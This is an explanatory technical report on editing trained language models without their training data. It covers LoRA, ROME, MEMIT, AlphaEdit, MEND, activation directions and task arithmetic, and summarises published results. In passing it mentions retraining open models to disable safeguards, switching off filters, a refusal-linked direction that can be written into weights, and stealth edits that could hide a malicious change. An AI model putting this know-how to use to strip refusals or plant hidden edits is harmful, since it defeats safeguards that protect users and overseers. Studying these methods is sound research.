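# Who could modify trained AI models without access to their training data, and how to restrict it

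## What it takes to change a trained model

A trained AI model consists of a file of numbers, called weights, and software that does arithmetic on them. A large language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, has billions of weights, which determine what text it produces for a given input. Anyone who can alter the weights can therefore alter the model's behaviour, even after the developer has finished training it. Businesses do this to fit a model to their own work, and other people do it to disable safeguards. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O’Brien and colleagues (2026) estimate that thousands of text models have been retrained to disable safeguards.

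None of these people needs the text, images and human feedback that the developer used to train the model, and most have never seen this data. Developers often publish the weights but keep the data private. *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (2025) says this is increasingly common and cites Llama 3, from Meta, and DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. How hard it is to change such a model, and so how many people could do it, depends on how training encodes behaviour in the weights.

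### Weights, gradients and the training data

Each weight is something like a knob, a comparison that *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026) uses for a network that steers a tractor. Training starts with the knobs at more or less random settings. The software feeds in a piece of text, and the model assigns a probability to every possible next word. This single run from input to output is a forward pass, and it leaves the weights as they were. A formula, the loss, then scores the result: the loss is high if the model gave a low probability to the word that in fact came next. From the loss the software computes the gradient, a list with one entry per weight, where each entry is the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight alone went up a little. Every weight then moves a small step the other way:

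θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ)

θ stands for all the weights, L for the loss, ∇L for its gradient and η for the step size. The developer repeats this step over billions or trillions of examples.

Once training ends, the developer could delete the data and the model would run exactly as before, because a forward pass uses only the weights and the input. A single linear layer, which multiplies its input x by a matrix of weights W, makes it easy to see why a later modifier can do without the data too. One gradient step on one example changes W by −η e xᵀ, where e is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. After T steps the layer is

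W_T = W₀ − η (e₁x₁ᵀ + e₂x₂ᵀ + … + e_T x_Tᵀ)

*The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022) expresses any linear layer trained by gradient descent as a function of its training examples, whose contributions are added together in the weights. The model stores only the total. Someone who wants to change the model's behaviour can add another contribution without knowing the earlier ones. But they cannot tell from the total which other behaviours depend on it, and so what the new contribution will disturb.

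A modifier finds out what a change did by running the model. Since behaviour depends only on the weights and the input, anyone with a copy can supply inputs and record the outputs before and after the change. Inspecting the weights is less informative. In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026), Takehi and colleagues at MIT report that an AI model could not tell from the weights which of two language models was sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users or agreed with them too readily. It could tell once it had access to the attention patterns, which exist only when a model runs. Running a model can still miss a behaviour that appears only on a rare input, unless someone tries that input.

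### Inside a language model

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, each of which takes the current vector as input and adds its result to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. The stream does no processing itself. What one layer adds stays there for later layers to use unless one of them cancels it out.

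The layers come in two sorts. Attention layers move information from one token's stream to another's. MLP layers (also "feed-forward layers") work on each token separately and hold about two-thirds of a typical transformer's weights. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed an interpretation of the MLP layer that much later work on editing models relies on. An MLP layer has two weight matrices. Geva and colleagues treat the rows of one as keys k₁, k₂, … and the rows of the other as values v₁, v₂, …, so that for an input x the layer computes

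MLP(x) = f(x·k₁) v₁ + f(x·k₂) v₂ + …

where f, in the simplest version, turns negative numbers into zero. A key that matches the input gets a positive coefficient, and the layer adds the corresponding value to the stream in that proportion. In their illustration, one key responds to text that describes a period of time and ends in "a", and its value raises the probability that the next word is "while".

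To test this, graduate students examined a sample of 160 of the 65,536 keys in a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text, looking at the 25 text fragments that activated each key most. They found at least one recurring pattern for every key, and 3.6 on average. The evidence on values is weaker. In the upper layers, a value's top-ranked word matched the actual next word of its key's strongest example up to 3.5% of the time, which is far above the 0.0004% expected by chance but still low. In the lower layers, the match was close to zero. Keys also usually act together. A typical input activated hundreds of keys per layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top prediction differed from that of every single value in it. Changing a few rows could therefore plausibly change one association, but it may also change other things.

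### Fine-tuning and LoRA

The standard way to change a finished model is to train it further, which is called fine-tuning. The modifier starts from the existing weights and runs the same loop of forward pass, gradient and small step on a comparatively small set of new examples or rewards. Full fine-tuning can change every weight, which takes a lot of memory. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) reports that fully fine-tuning GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights, takes 1.2 terabytes of GPU memory and produces a 350-gigabyte file for each version.

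Their alternative, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on. For a weight matrix W₀ with d rows and k columns, the adapted matrix is

W = W₀ + BA

where B has d rows and only r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The number r, the rank, can be very small. In GPT-3 a matrix can measure 12,288 by 12,288, so a full update to it has about 151 million entries, while at rank 4 B and A together have about 98,000. B starts out as all zeros, so at first the add-on has no effect, and gradient descent then adjusts B and A only. Hu and colleagues got the training memory for GPT-3 down to 350 gigabytes and the file that holds the change down to 35 megabytes, at no loss of quality on most of their tests. Whoever runs the model can add BA into W₀ permanently, or subtract it again and put in a different add-on.

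### What counts as changing the model

People can steer a language model through its input, through its internal signals while it runs, or through its weights, a division that Alpay and Alpay (2025), in *Manipulating Transformer-Based Models*, also use. Only the last of these changes the model. A system prompt, the standing text that an operator places ahead of every user's message, can transform how a model answers, but the old behaviour returns as soon as the operator deletes it. The same goes for an operator whose software adds a vector to the residual stream during each forward pass to strengthen some behaviour: switch the software off and the effect is gone. (It is sometimes possible to fold such a vector into the weights for good, and from then on the model has changed.)

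Training a second model on the first one's outputs is a less obvious case. The second model can reproduce much of the first one's behaviour, with whatever alterations the trainer wants. The trainer needs only the original's answers, not write access to it, and the original's weights don't change. If the second model began as somebody else's open-weight model, the trainer has modified that model.

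In most cases, you can tell whether someone has changed a model by running its weights in standard software, with an empty prompt and nothing else attached, and checking whether it behaves differently from the original. For example, a company might connect a model to a store of its own documents, so that a search program pastes relevant passages into the prompt. Adding a document will change the answers, perhaps a great deal, but the model will answer as it did before if the store is disconnected. The company has changed the system, not the model. Filters that block harmful requests or answers are also part of the system. Casper and colleagues point out that anyone with an open-weight model can trivially switch such filters off, and doing so changes no weights.

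A LoRA add-on is harder to classify, but it is a change to the model even when the operator keeps it separate from the base weights. Merging the add-on gives the same output as keeping it separate, because x(W₀ + BA) = xW₀ + xBA, so it would be odd to count only the merged version as a modification. The add-on also consists of weights set by training, and the test should load all such weights. A separate add-on is awkward to check for, since comparing the base file with the developer's release would show no difference. *S-LoRA* (2023), for example, describes a way to serve thousands of add-ons from one shared base model whose file stays unchanged.

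### "Without access to the training data"

Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani (2026), in *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming*, write a modification as a procedure E that takes the weights θ of one or more networks and a specification s, and returns new weights:

E(θ, s) = θ′

The specification s states what the modifier wants and includes any examples the modifier supplies. A modification is made without access to the training data if s includes none of the original training data. Accidental overlap does not count as access if the modifier neither knows of it nor relies on it. Some overlap is likely, because developers train on much of the public web and a modifier may well use some of the same pages. The definition still allows very different amounts of new data, and the amount used to get a given result matters.

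Often the modifier has a small new dataset with the desired outputs. In *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026), an AI editor received a language model's weights and sixteen examples with their expected outputs. The edits did not carry over to other wordings of the prompt, so a few examples can specify a behaviour too narrowly. Methods that don't use gradients may still need such data. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026), an open model with 27 billion weights edited itself using only forward passes, without any training, but it worked from graded maths practice problems, and grading requires the right answers.

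A modifier may instead have only unlabelled prompts, which are realistic inputs without the desired outputs. Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani gave GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, a small network that classifies sensor readings, and told Astra that a new sensor would rotate, scale and shift the readings by unknown amounts. Given 4 to 64 unlabelled readings from the new sensor, Astra adapted the network successfully in 47 of 49 attempts.

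A modifier with no task data has only the weights, a description of the goal and general knowledge. Astra had to adapt a classifier of 12 pet breeds to photographs with 3 to 7 of the 12 colour values missing from every small block, without seeing any photographs. It succeeded in 49 of 50 attempts. Astra didn't have the training data, but one layer of the classifier stored the variance of 96 quantities over the training photographs. From these variances, Astra calculated how colour values in the photographs vary together, which let it estimate the missing values from the rest.

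These last two situations differ little for language models, since anyone can type plausible prompts, but they do differ for models that take images or sensor readings. In one task, Astra had to merge two image classifiers, and it tested its work on images it had made up. The researchers had trained idle parts of the networks to respond to artificial images, and as they made that training stronger, Astra's successes fell from 10 in 10 attempts to 2.

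Across the whole benchmark, Astra passed all 448 cases in which the weights alone determined the right answer. Of its 243 failures, 228 were in cases where the answer depended on how a network behaves on real data that Astra did not have. Missing data is evidently a handicap, but it may be a shrinking one. On 15 of the hardest photograph cases, Astra passed 1 and its successor, Astra 6.2, passed 14. These networks were all small, so the rates are weak evidence about large language models. *Edits Without Abilities* (2026) recounts that Takehi and colleagues concluded that editing weights could remove an obstacle that hid an ability but could not supply an ability the model lacked. If that is right in general, someone who wants to add a new ability will usually need data that contains it.

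### Access, data, computing and skill

To make a particular change to a trained model, a person must meet four requirements. One is access, which means being able to change the weights, either by holding them or through a service that fine-tunes a model on request. Being able to chat with a model does not provide this access, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model has it in full.

Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compare how many examples various methods need to change a single fact, such as who holds an office, and how much of the model each method changes. Their paper, *Position*, from the machine-learning conference ICML, argues that model editing poses serious safety risks.

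| Method | Examples per fact | Original weights changed | Weights added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | thousands | 100% | none |
| LoRA | hundreds | none | about 1% |
| MEND | 1 | up to 4% | none |
| MALMEN | 1 | up to 7% | none |
| ROME | 1 | up to 1% | none |
| MEMIT | 1 | up to 3.4% | none |
| IKE | 33 | none | none |

ROME and MEMIT locate the weights behind a fact and compute new values for them. MEND and MALMEN use a helper network to predict the necessary change, and the "1" excludes the substantial training this network needs before the first edit. IKE puts its 33 examples in the prompt and changes no weights, so it fails the test above, although the literature classes it as editing. The entries for fine-tuning are orders of magnitude, not measured minimums. Most importantly, the numbers in the table are for changing one fact. They support the claim that a single example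 can be enough to rewrite a fact, but changing how a model behaves across many subjects is a different task, and these numbers do not show what it requires.

The computing required varies just as widely. Full fine-tuning of a model the size of GPT-3 takes a cluster of GPUs, while Fan and colleagues' 27-billion-weight model made its most successful edits to itself in sessions of a few hours on a single GPU. Youssef and colleagues report that changing ten facts in a model with 7 billion weights takes almost 170 seconds with MEMIT and less than 7 with MEND, provided that MEND's helper network already exists. Someone who trains the helper once can then make edits with little computing, and someone who downloads a finished helper doesn't even need to train it.

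Skill is the hardest of the four to measure. Youssef and colleagues note that free software libraries apply several editing methods to many models and come with worked examples. They judge that people with limited programming ability can use these libraries, but they did not test this with novices. Devising a new method or noticing that an edit has damaged something else still takes expertise, though AI models that edit weights from a plain-language description have begun to supply some of it.

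## Rewriting one fact or association in the weights

The weights that lead a language model to complete "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle" also contribute to many other answers. Model editing means computing a change to some of these weights that alters one answer and leaves the rest as they were. Many methods, known as locate-then-edit, pick the layer that supplies the fact and then solve an equation for that layer's new weights. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced one of the simplest, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), and several later methods vary its formula.

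### Finding the layer, the key and the value

ROME treats a fact as a subject (the Space Needle), a relation (is in the city of) and an object (Seattle). To find out which layers supply the object, Meng and colleagues run the model three times on the same prompt. In the first run, they leave the model unaltered and record every internal vector. In the second, they add random noise to the vectors for the subject's name, which usually stops the model from giving the right answer. In the third, they add the same noise but restore a single vector from the first run. If the right answer becomes more likely again, that vector matters for the fact.

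They did this for 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights and 48 layers, completed correctly. The right answer had an average probability of 27.0% in the normal run and 8.5% with noise. Putting back one vector, at the last token of the subject's name in layer 15, raised the probability by 8.7 percentage points. At that token, the MLP layers accounted for up to 6.6 points and the attention layers for up to 1.6. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLP layers in the middle of the model supply facts about a subject as the model processes the end of the subject's name.

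Someone modifying a model can skip this tracing because ROME edits a preset layer, chosen from averages over many facts. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) gives layer 6 as the default for the model GPT-J. *CounterMoral* (2026), which applied ROME to moral judgements, used the default layer from a free editing toolkit without any tracing.

The edit changes W, the second weight matrix of the chosen MLP layer. Geva and colleagues treated each row of this matrix as a separate value, whereas Meng and colleagues treat the matrix as a whole, with the full input vector k as the key and the output Wk as the value. They need a key that represents the subject and a value that leads to the new answer.

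For the key, they feed in short texts that end in the subject's name, each with a different random opening, and average the vectors that enter W at the last token of the name. Averaging makes the edit depend less on the words before the name. For the value, they substitute a trial vector for the layer's output at that token. They then adjust this vector, not the weights, by gradient descent for at most 20 steps, until the model gives the new answer, say "Paris", a high probability. A second term in the loss penalises any change in how the model continues "Space Needle is a", so that the model still treats the subject as a tower.

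With k and v in hand, ROME replaces W by

W′ = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

where C is a matrix that summarises the keys of ordinary text. The whole edit takes about two seconds for GPT-2 XL on one GPU.

### Why the formula has this form

Of all the changes that make W′k equal v, this one disturbs the layer's other outputs least. Write Δ for the change W′ − W, and let K be a matrix whose columns k₁, k₂, … are the keys of ordinary text. The edit moves the output for kᵢ by Δkᵢ, so the total squared disturbance is

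‖ΔK‖² = ‖Δk₁‖² + ‖Δk₂‖² + …

The task is to minimise this sum on the condition that Δk = v − Wk. By the standard method of Lagrange multipliers, the minimum satisfies

ΔC = Λkᵀ, with C = KKᵀ

where Λ is a column of multipliers still to find. Multiplying by C⁻¹ gives Δ = Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, and putting this into the condition gives Λ = (v − Wk)/(kᵀC⁻¹k), which completes the formula. Meng and colleagues start from a slightly different goal, which is that W′ should still fit the old pairs of keys and values as well as possible. The two goals coincide if training left W at the best least-squares fit to those pairs, and they assume that it did.

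The change Δ is a single column multiplied by a single row, which mathematicians call a rank-one matrix. (This regularity can give away the edited layer and relation, according to *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025).)

C is the only part of the formula that reflects everything else the layer does, and it can be estimated without the original training data. Meng and colleagues estimated it for GPT-2 XL by running the model on random Wikipedia articles and recording 100,000 keys, although OpenAI had trained the model on a different corpus, WebText. The overall scale of C cancels out of the formula, so an average over a sample is enough. The same C can be reused for every later edit to that layer.

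A layer with two inputs and two outputs is enough to see the formula at work. Take

W = [[1, 0], [0, 1]], C = [[1, 0], [0, 4]], k = (1, 1), v = (3, 1)

This C means that the second coordinate of ordinary keys has a mean square four times that of the first. The layer now returns (1, 1) for k, so the edit must add (2, 0). Since C⁻¹k = (1, 0.25) and kᵀC⁻¹k = 1.25, the result is

W′ = [[2.6, 0.4], [0, 1]]

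As a check, W′k = (2.6 + 0.4, 0 + 1) = (3, 1) = v. The edit changes the output for the common input (0, 1) from (0, 1) to (0.4, 1), a shift of 0.4. Replacing C with the identity matrix would give [[2, 1], [0, 1]], which also maps k to v but shifts the output for (0, 1) by 1.0. However, using C shifts the output for the rarer input (1, 0) by 1.6 instead of 1.0. Weighted by how common each direction is, the squared disturbance is 3.2 with C and 5 without it. ROME thus shifts side effects toward inputs that are rare in ordinary text, but does not remove them.

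### How researchers score an edit

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, list the four properties that papers on editing usually test:

- Reliability is the share of edits after which the model gives the new answer to the question used for the edit.
- Generalisation is the same share for rewordings of that question.
- Locality is the extent to which answers about unrelated facts stay the same.
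- Portability is the extent to which the model applies the new fact in reasoning.

Many papers say "efficacy" for reliability and "specificity" for locality. Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements that they compiled for the purpose, with locality prompts about closely related subjects. These are their results for GPT-2 XL on 7,500 of the statements, one edit at a time:

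| | Reliability | Generalisation | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning of one layer | 100% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| ROME | 100% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

Fine-tuning on the new fact also changed the model's answers about related subjects, while ROME hardly changed them. However, the test is lenient, because it counts an edit as a success if the new answer is more probable than the old one, whether or not the model would write it. Edits also work in only one direction, so changing what the model says about the Space Needle does not change its answer to a question about the iconic landmark in Seattle. Changing that answer takes a second edit.

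### Many facts at once

ROME writes one fact at a time. MEMIT, from Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, writes thousands together. It stacks the new keys in a matrix K₁ and the new values in V₁, and computes

Δ = R K₁ᵀ (C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹, with R = V₁ − WK₁

R is the gap between the outputs the modifier wants and the current ones. C₀ is the average of kkᵀ over ordinary text, multiplied by a number λ. ROME meets its new value exactly, whereas MEMIT compromises between the new associations and the old ones. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) explains that λ sets how strongly the layer keeps its old associations relative to the new ones. MEMIT also divides the change among several layers (layers 3 to 8 in GPT-J) so that no single layer has to change much. The MEMIT paper states that outsiders cannot obtain the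 keys from a model's original training and that the method needs only the average of kkᵀ.

Meng and colleagues used MEMIT to put 10,000 facts into GPT-J, which has 6 billion weights, and measured 96.7% reliability and 89.7% generalisation. Accuracy on unrelated facts was 26.6%, compared with 27.0% before the edits. When they made the same 10,000 edits one after another with ROME, reliability was 21.0% and accuracy on unrelated facts fell to 0.9%.

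In *AlphaEdit*, Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) make preserving old associations a constraint on the edit, instead of trading it off against the edit. They collect keys from 100,000 Wikipedia facts and find the directions that these keys hardly use. A projection matrix P restricts the update Δ to those directions, so that ΔP multiplied by any of the collected keys is zero or nearly zero. This is impossible in the two-by-two example, because ordinary keys use both coordinates. If C were [[0, 0], [0, 4]], ordinary keys would never use the first coordinate, and the edited matrix could be [[3, 0], [0, 1]]. This matrix still turns (1, 1) into (3, 1) and leaves (0, 1) unchanged.

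Fang and colleagues made 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B in successive batches. On CounterFact, AlphaEdit reached 98.9% reliability and 94.2% generalisation, compared with 65.7% and 64.7% for MEMIT. With AlphaEdit, locality fell from 89.5% to 67.9%, despite a mathematical proof that the edits don't change preserved knowledge. The proof covers only the keys in the sample, and the software treats directions that are only slightly used as unused.

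MEND, from *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (2021), uses trained helper networks instead of solving an equation. It begins with the ordinary fine-tuning gradient for the new fact, which for one layer and one token is again a column times a row. The helpers take these two vectors and return a modified pair, which the software uses to build the update. The helpers are trained on practice edits, as *PropMEND* (2025) describes. Each practice edit comes with a reworded question and an unrelated one, and training adjusts the helpers until the edited model answers the first correctly and the second as before. The practice edits need not come from the original training data. Meng and colleagues estimate in the ROME paper that training takes hours or days, after which an edit takes about a tenth of a second. But the helpers fit only the model they were trained on. According to *A Survey on Knowledge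 Editing of Neural Networks* (2023), MEND gradually stops working as edits move the weights away from their original values.

### Why some layers allow more selective edits

How precisely someone can edit a layer depends on the layer as well as the method. *Stealth edits to large language models* (Sutton, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) derives a limit for edits meant to change the response to one exact prompt. Such an edit overwrites one neuron in an MLP layer. The neuron's incoming weights become a detector for the prompt's vector, and its outgoing weights supply the new output. The edit is selective if other prompts don't set off the detector.

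Standard language models rescale the vectors that enter such a layer, so that these lie roughly on the surface of a sphere. The detector responds to a small cap of the sphere around the chosen prompt. How many other prompts fall inside the cap depends on how widely prompts spread out, and Sutton and colleagues measure this with a quantity called intrinsic dimension. If x and y are the vectors of two randomly drawn prompts, then

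n(δ) = −1 − log₂ P(⟨x − y, y⟩ ≥ δ)

where ⟨ , ⟩ is the inner product and P the probability. On a sphere of radius 1, the condition amounts to x and y being close together. The more rarely this happens, the higher n is. The "−1" makes the definition agree with the everyday one, because points spread evenly through a d-dimensional ball have n(0) = d.

The theorem states that a random prompt sets off the detector with a probability of at most

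2^(−(1 + n)/2)

Here n is the intrinsic dimension at δ = 2θ(θ − 2), and θ sets the width of the cap. If one random prompt lands in the cap with probability p, two independent prompts both land there with probability p². Two prompts in the same small cap must be close to each other, and by the definition of n, two random prompts are that close with probability 2^(−(1 + n)). So p² is at most 2^(−(1 + n)), and p is at most 2^(−(1 + n)/2), which is about one in a thousand when n is 19 and about one in a million when n is 39.

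Sutton and colleagues used 20,000 Wikipedia prompts to estimate n for Llama 3 8B, GPT-J and Mamba, which has a different design. n was low in early layers and peaked about halfway through the models, where their edits also worked best. When they tried 1,000 edits from each of two benchmarks, virtually no other prompt in the benchmark set off a detector in the middle and later layers. The property that lets a modifier correct one answer with little effect on others also helps an attacker hide a malicious edit.

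The theorem doesn't directly apply to ROME, which has no detector and slightly shifts the output for almost every input. The theorem also covers only false alarms. A detector that doesn't respond to nearly all other prompts may well not respond to a rewording of the target prompt either, so high selectivity can reduce generalisation.

### Natural wording and consequences

The near-perfect scores in older studies are due in large part to how researchers tested. Yang and colleagues gathered 19,249 questions from three standard question-answering sets, selected those that a model got wrong, and edited the right answers into the model one at a time. They then let the model answer freely, as it would for a user. Across six editing methods, the edited Llama 2 7B chat model gave the right answer 38.5% of the time, compared with about 96% in the usual tests.

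That average slightly understates how well the methods described here perform. A corrected version of ROME scored 58.5%, MEMIT 55.2% and a form of fine-tuning 61.1%, while MEND scored 33.3%. Two methods that store edits in added modules, WISE and GRACE, lowered the average with scores of 21.6% and 1.2%. For ROME and MEMIT, a little over half of the edits succeeded, or about 40 to 45% when the question was also reworded.

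Most of the gap arises because the older tests supply the correct beginning of the answer while the model produces the rest, so an early mistake cannot lead to others. They also cut off the output at the length of the right answer. When Yang and colleagues changed only the cutoff, letting Llama 3 8B stop by itself, ROME's score dropped from 95.4% to 47.8%. The edited models often gave the right answer and then spoiled it by continuing, as when one followed "April 1st" with "ends at noon on April 2nd".

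*Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (Guo, Mao and Guo, 2026) traces part of the problem with rewordings to the key. In an ordinary language model, each token's vector depends only on the text before it. At the end of "Space Needle", the model has not yet processed "is in the city of", so the edit attaches to the name and the words before it, not to the question. Near-copies of the original prompt trigger the edit, but paraphrases and reversed questions may not.

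Diffusion language models, which fill in masked words using the text on both sides, lack this restriction. Guo and colleagues fitted one edit in these models to many partly masked versions of the same statement, in both directions. Correct answers to reversed questions rose from 22.4% to 63.2% in LLaDA-8B and from 20.3% to 83.6% in Dream-7B. Published editing methods for ordinary models gain less than three points on the same test.

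Getting a model to answer correctly about the consequences of an edited fact is harder still. If a modifier edits a model to place the Space Needle in Paris, the model should also answer that visitors there pay in euros. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Robust Large Language Model Editing*, tested Qwen3-8B on multi-step questions like this from the MQuAKE benchmark. ROME changed the edited fact in 98% of cases, but the model answered only 23.9% of the multi-step questions correctly. With AlphaEdit, it answered 23.5% correctly. Neither method improved on the unedited model, which scored 25.0%.

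MEND did somewhat better, at 38.4%, and reached 73.2% when Chen and colleagues added a little similar data to its practice edits. Their own learned editor rose from 47.9% to 88.8% with the same addition. An editor can therefore learn to update what follows from a changed fact, but it seems to need examples of such consequences. This takes more data than the single new fact that ROME requires, but not the original training data.

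### Edits in sequence

Someone who keeps a model up to date will edit it repeatedly, and each edit starts from weights that earlier edits have altered. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) found that a model edited this way with ROME or MEMIT gradually loses earlier edits and other facts, then abruptly breaks down. ROME lost almost three times as many earlier edits as MEMIT.

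In the stricter test by Yang and colleagues, ROME and MEMIT had reliability of 0.2% or less after 1,000 edits in a row, and MEND had zero. Fine-tuning kept 40.5% on average over three models, but its locality was 20% at best. MEMIT did better when the edits were made together, and best with all 1,000 in a single batch, but no method tested in batches reached 30% reliability. MEMIT's 96.7% score for 10,000 facts is evidently a poor guide to how an edited model would answer a user.

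AlphaEdit holds up over more edits. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, confirmed most of the original results and extended the test to 10,000 edits. Performance held up to 3,000 edits and declined after about 5,000. Large numbers of edits also reduced the model's general abilities and impaired its refusal behaviour. The method's advantage carried over unevenly to newer model families such as Qwen2.5, Gemma 2 and Phi-3, which they attribute to differences in design. Phi-3, for example, merges weight matrices that AlphaEdit's software treats as separate.

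The latest editing methods can withstand more edits. In *More Edits, More Stable*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied two that withstand 20,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, made in 200 batches, and found that both rely on the same normalisation step. For each edit, they take the layer's input vector and the gradient with respect to the layer's output, subtract the average of all such vectors so far, and divide by their standard deviation. Performance collapsed when the researchers removed this step. With it, the second half of the edits went better after the first half than from a fresh start.

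Their explanation is that each edit improves the estimates of average and spread. This keeps each update small and nearly at right angles to the earlier ones, so updates neither pile up nor overwrite each other. The proof assumes that the gradients drift less and less as editing proceeds, which their measurements support. If the result holds up, the number of edits is no longer the main obstacle. But an edit that survives a long sequence can still miss the paraphrases or consequences it missed at first.

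### Fine-tuning after an edit

People who download an open-weight model often fine-tune it, and they may not know that somebody edited it earlier. In *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Wen and Zhang (2025) edited 50 facts in GPT-2 XL with several methods, then fine-tuned the model on unrelated material, such as web text, film reviews or instructions with answers. The model lost the edited facts much more often than facts from its original training, about 80% of which it recalled both before and after fine-tuning. ROME and MEMIT edits were the most fragile in three of the four kinds of fine-tuning. In the fourth, which used other facts in the same format as the edits, ROME edits lasted best. Edits by MALMEN, a successor to MEND, were the most durable overall, and a smaller experiment on Llama 3 8B had similar results.

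Fifty facts are a small sample, but the pattern has a plausible cause. ROME puts the whole change into one layer, where fine-tuning can overwrite it. Wen and Zhang also tested ROME edits in an early layer by fine-tuning only the layers after the 40th, and the edited facts then survived as well as the others. A company could protect a correction this way if it knows which layer holds the edit.

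## Carrying a behaviour into the weights from examples, prompts or another model

ROME and its successors need a subject, whose name supplies the key, and a new answer, which supplies the value. Behaviours such as a formal tone or a habit of replying in French have no such subject or answer. To write one into the weights, a modifier usually copies it from the model's own response to a prompt, from another model that somebody has fine-tuned, or from text that another model produced. A newer option is to use a network trained to turn a document or a description directly into a LoRA add-on.

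### Directions in a model's internal signals

Most chat models can write formally if someone asks them to. The request must change something in the residual stream, and an activation direction is an estimate of that change. To get one, you write pairs of prompts that differ only in the behaviour, such as "Explain formally how rain forms" and "Explain casually how rain forms". You run the model on each prompt and record its internal vector at a chosen layer, often at the last token. With n pairs, the direction is

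d = (1/n) [(h₁⁺ − h₁⁻) + … + (hₙ⁺ − hₙ⁻)]

where h⁺ is the vector for the formal prompt in a pair and h⁻ the vector for the casual one. The subtraction removes what the two prompts share, above all the topic, and the averaging shrinks accidental differences. Suppose the vectors had only two entries. A pair about rain gives (3, 5) and (1, 5), and a pair about bread gives (6, 2) and (4, 1). The differences are (2, 0) and (2, 1), and their average is (2, 0.5). The change of topic moved the vectors a long way but has dropped out of the result, and the stray 1 in the second pair counts for half as much.

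Software can then add αd to the stream on every forward pass, where α sets the strength. A positive α makes the prose more formal and a negative one makes it more casual. To make the effect permanent, the modifier has to write the vector into the weights. This is easy in layers that add a fixed vector b, called a bias, to their output, because replacing b with b + αd has the same effect as adding αd during the run. If a layer has no bias, the modifier has to add one or approximate the shift by changing a weight matrix. AI models can now write such directions into weights when asked, and one well-known direction is associated with refusing requests. The method takes a few prompts and some forward passes, without any gradients or example answers, but the modifier must have the weights to read the internal vectors.

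The method has three limitations. The direction d contains everything that differs systematically between the two sets of prompts, so if the formal prompts are also longer, d will partly represent length. If α is too large, the later layers receive vectors unlike any in training, and the model's text gets worse. A direction can only strengthen or weaken something the model already does.

The effect of a new signal also depends on where it enters the model. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model until it favoured a particular animal. They then ran the original model with some of its internal vectors replaced by those of the fine-tuned one, a blunter intervention than adding an averaged direction. Replacing the MLP outputs in the first half of the layers transferred the preference at many token positions, but not at the last token before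 the answer. This suggests that attention layers have to process the signal first.

### Adding and subtracting weight differences

The weight difference τ is a model's fine-tuned weights minus its original weights θ₀. In task arithmetic, a modifier can scale τ, add it to a model or subtract it from one. The modifier needs both sets of weights but no data, because someone else has already done the fine-tuning.

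Suppose a model computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and starts with the weights (2, 1). Fine-tuning it on one task gives (3, 1), and fine-tuning the original on another gives (2, 3), so the differences are (1, 0) and (0, 2). Adding both differences to the original weights gives (3, 3), which combines the two changes without further training. Subtracting the first difference from the original weights gives (1, 1), which weakens the first behaviour. But if the second round of fine-tuning had ended at (1, 3), its difference would be (−1, 2), and adding both differences would give (2, 3), cancelling the first task's change.

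In this toy model the output is linear in the weights, so the effects of two differences add up exactly. In a real network they do so only approximately:

f(θ₀ + τ) ≈ f(θ₀) + Jτ

J holds the rate at which each output changes with each weight. The approximation is good when τ is small, and how small it must be depends on the network.

The arithmetic also assumes that the models have a common ancestor. Consider a network with one input and two hidden units:

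y = 2·max(0, x) + 5·max(0, −x)

The first unit responds to positive inputs and the second to negative ones. Fine-tuning raises the first output weight from 2 to 3, so the difference is (1, 0). A second network has the same two units in the opposite order, with output weights (5, 2), so it gives the same output for every input as the first network did before fine-tuning. Adding (1, 0) to its weights produces (6, 2). Its output for x = 1 stays at 2 when it should have risen to 3, and its output for x = −1 rises from 5 to 6 when it should have stayed the same.

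A layer with n hidden units has n! orderings that all compute the same function, and two training runs from different random starts will almost never arrive at the same one. In the example, swapping the entries of the difference to get (0, 1) solves the problem. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews methods for matching the orderings of real networks. Git Re-Basin, from 2023, looks for the reordering that best matches one model's units to another's, to allow separately trained models to be merged. Later work extended the idea to transformers. But separately trained models usually differ in what their units compute as well as in their order, so even the best match is imperfect.

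The usual way around this is to stay within one family of models. A company that fine-tuned last year's release can try adding the resulting weight changes to this year's release. This is promising if the developer trained the new release from the old one, but hopeless if the developer started again from random weights, unless the company first aligns the two models' weights.

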